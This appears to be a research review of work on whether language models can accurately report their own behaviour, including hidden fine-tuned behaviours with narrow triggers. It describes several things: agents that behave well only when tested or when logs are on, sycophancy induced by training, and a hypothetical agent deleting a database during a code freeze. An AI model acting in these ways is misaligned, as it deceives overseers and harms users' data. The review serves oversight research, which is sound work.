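The best-known evidence for self-knowledge concerns single replies rather than traits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their reply to a particular prompt, for example what the second character would be if they continued a given sentence. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate context to get the real reply. Models did poorly at first, but after training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

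To test whether another model could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself could, researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

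A model could get these answers right without knowing anything about its general tendencies. The question contains the whole prompt, so the model may work out its reply and pick out the second character before writing anything. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and think it a plausible mechanism. It would explain why models failed when the reply was long, for example when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further objection that one model may predict another badly simply because they differ in training data or in how they learn. GPT-4o tends to finish sentences in its own way, so it may imitate Llama poorly however many examples it sees.

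The advantage can be real despite both points, but a developer who has the prompt can just run the model on it. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to what a developer would want to know. It predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5 percent accuracy.

### Describing what training put there

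Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing models' knowledge of their own tendencies. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples, to make some models seek risk and others avoid it. The examples contained choices but no description of what those choices had in common. When the researchers asked how the models approached lotteries, the models trained to seek risk described themselves as risk-seeking.

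A model that has none of its choices in context cannot infer from them whether it is risk-seeking or cautious, and it could not work this out from general knowledge of AI assistants either. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training on risky choices may also have taught the model to call itself risk-seeking. The description would then be true because the same training produced both the tendency and the description, without the model consulting its tendency.

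Later work on the mechanism leaves both readings open. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small adapter, a set of added weights, was enough to produce such self-descriptions. Adding a single vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour. In a similar result, models could report a taste for risk that came only from an added vector. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the models detect something in their own activations. But a vector that represents risk might instead make both risky options and the word "risk-seeking" more probable, just as injecting a concept can make its name more probable.

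Plunkett and colleagues asked models to describe themselves more precisely than with a label. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between pairs of condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and Macbeth preferred the condo with the higher Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the condo's score on attribute i. The training examples included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

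The researchers then used a fresh set of choices to estimate the models' actual weights, and asked the models in separate contexts to state them. Stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the original models' answers correlated with the same weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result.

The models could not have inferred the weights from a choice in front of them either. But they had seen 50 of Macbeth's choices during training, and may have learned Macbeth's preferences the way they would learn anyone's. Training a model on the same choices, described as someone else's and never made by the model, would show how much of the accuracy depends on the model having made the choices itself. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect.

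A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters those examples left out. It also raised the correlation for 100 new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Nobody had trained the models to have particular preferences for these characters, so this is better evidence that the skill generalizes. But an outsider could probably guess many of the weights, because a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean presumably relies on ordinary ideas about what he would want.

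### Reporting a hidden behaviour

An agent that deletes data only in rare circumstances poses a harder problem. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite earlier work showing that models are severely limited in describing fine-tuned behaviour when a narrow trigger sets it off. They train an adapter specifically for the model under investigation, to make that model report what it has learned.

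As in concept injection, they first find a vector for the learned behaviour by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on its fine-tuning data. They then train the adapter to keep that vector active while the model answers general questions about itself. They also add a constraint so that the model describes the behaviour without performing it, for example by mentioning French in an English sentence instead of switching to French.

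The method produced correct reports for all seven behaviours tested in versions of Qwen3-14B. An older method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones. On the same seven behaviours, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the behaviour, and where it failed, its reports named a wrong behaviour more than 95 percent of the time. The newer method roughly halved the rate of false reports.

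Much of the content of these reports could come from the fine-tuning data without any self-knowledge, because Kutsyk and Zieliński compute the vector from that data. Anyone with the data could notice, for instance, that a rare marker always precedes a reply in French. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that the reports contain more than this, since some include predictions of broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the examples. Those predictions would be information about the model itself, although a well-informed reader of the data might also suspect such misbehaviour, because researchers already know that narrow fine-tuning can cause it.

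### Training the description

Two projects from June 2026 train a model to describe its ordinary behaviour more accurately. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, taught Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a hint in the prompt were removed. They got the correct explanations by running the original model with and without the hint. But learning to explain also alters a model's behaviour, so these explanations gradually go out of date. To limit this, the researchers minimized

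L = −log p(e | q) + λ KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

The first term is small when the model answers a question q about its behaviour with the recorded explanation e. The second term, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's answers y to ordinary prompts x have moved from those of the original model, p₀.

The researchers then checked whether the explanations fitted the trained model or the original one. When the two models called for different explanations, the ones given fitted the trained model 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit users and 63 percent for refusals. This is surprising, because all the training examples described the original model. When λ was zero, the explanations fitted the original better.

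Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. Changes that altered the answer tended to alter the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, so the model seems to use some of the same computation for both. But as in the tests by Binder and colleagues, the question contains the full prompt, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that.

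*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and what it does. The model describes its behaviour in one context and acts in another, and neither context contains the output from the other. A scoring procedure checks whether the description predicts the action. Training can then change the description, the behaviour or both.

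In the simpler of two tests, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. For half of them, it saw only flips and was never told the bias. It then had to state the probability p of heads. For a run with h heads and t tails, its score was h log p + t log(1 − p), which is highest when p = h/(h + t). Training on 40 of these coins improved the model's answers about ten others, raising the R² between stated and actual bias from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. The coins were invented, so outside knowledge could not help, and the model must have drawn on what it had learned from the flips.

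In the other test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules for when it refuses various kinds of request, and Google's Gemini used them to write requests that Llama should refuse under those rules. Llama refused 36 percent of these requests before Pres and colleagues trained its descriptions and 92 percent afterwards, and it still answered nearly all the requests that its rules allowed. When they trained the behaviour instead, Llama's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, but by one measure its rules became less useful for predicting what it would do.

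### When behaviour changes again

Training a model to describe itself is of little use if the descriptions become inaccurate at the next update. Alongside the explanation training, Guo and colleagues gave the model other training that changed its behaviour, such as empathetic dialogues that increase sycophancy, without adding any new explanations. The model's explanations changed to match its new behaviour. The model also learned answers to invented nonsense questions this way, and it explained those answers correctly 90.5 percent of the time. But because both kinds of training ran together, the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers change a model after its explanation training has ended.

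Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own replies, then fine-tuned it on replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new reply 35.4 percent of the time and its old one 21.7 percent. Its predictions had shifted towards its new behaviour, but most were still wrong.

Blandfort and Pawar had less success with rates of behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, and the models partly described how they used to behave. The skill also did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. Their explanation is that a model's reply to a single prompt is formed in one forward pass, where training can connect a report to it. How often a model gives way across hundreds of prompts is not represented in any single pass, so training can only teach the model this rate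 as a fact about itself, which may go out of date.

This distinction fits most of the results, since the successes mainly concern single prompts. Llama's refusal rules are a partial exception because each covers a whole category of requests, and agreement improved even for two categories left out of training. A general question about code freezes is more like those rules than like a question about the second character of a reply, so how much training would help is uncertain.

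### Agreement that has itself been trained

A close match between a model's descriptions and its behaviour is surprising if nobody trained the model to produce one, and self-knowledge is one possible explanation. After such training, a match is expected. If an agent that respects restrictions and one that merely behaves well during tests both reach 95 percent agreement, that score doesn't help a developer tell them apart, because it is equally likely for either agent (a likelihood ratio of 1).

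The agreement score can be the same whether training changed the model's description or its behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between the two. If training fits the description to the behaviour, a rule such as "I ask before deleting data" reports something that was already true of the agent. If the agent stated the rule first and training then made it comply, the result may be better for users, but the original statement revealed nothing about how the agent behaved at the time.

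A model can also score well by giving a vague explanation. Without safeguards, the models in the *Self-CTRL* experiments often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which almost any reply can satisfy. The researchers therefore asked for specific conditions and added judges with conflicting ethical views, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule. Even a specific rule needs to be tested on both refusals and compliance, and the method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which complied so readily that there were few refusals for its rules to explain.

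A model's trained description of its own behaviour can still add information to a single transcript, because it may reflect how the model behaves in many situations and the model writes it without seeing the action. It adds much less to the full set of behaviour used in training. It is useful for predicting cases that the developer has not measured, but Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours, which probably include deleting a database during a freeze.

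Accurate prediction also doesn't identify the motive. OpenAI's trained confessions sometimes left out the motive too. One agent might ask for approval because of the freeze, and another because it expects someone to read the logs. "I ask before deleting data" describes both agents correctly as long as the logs are on. If the training never includes a case where the logs are off, it doesn't reward the second agent for mentioning them.
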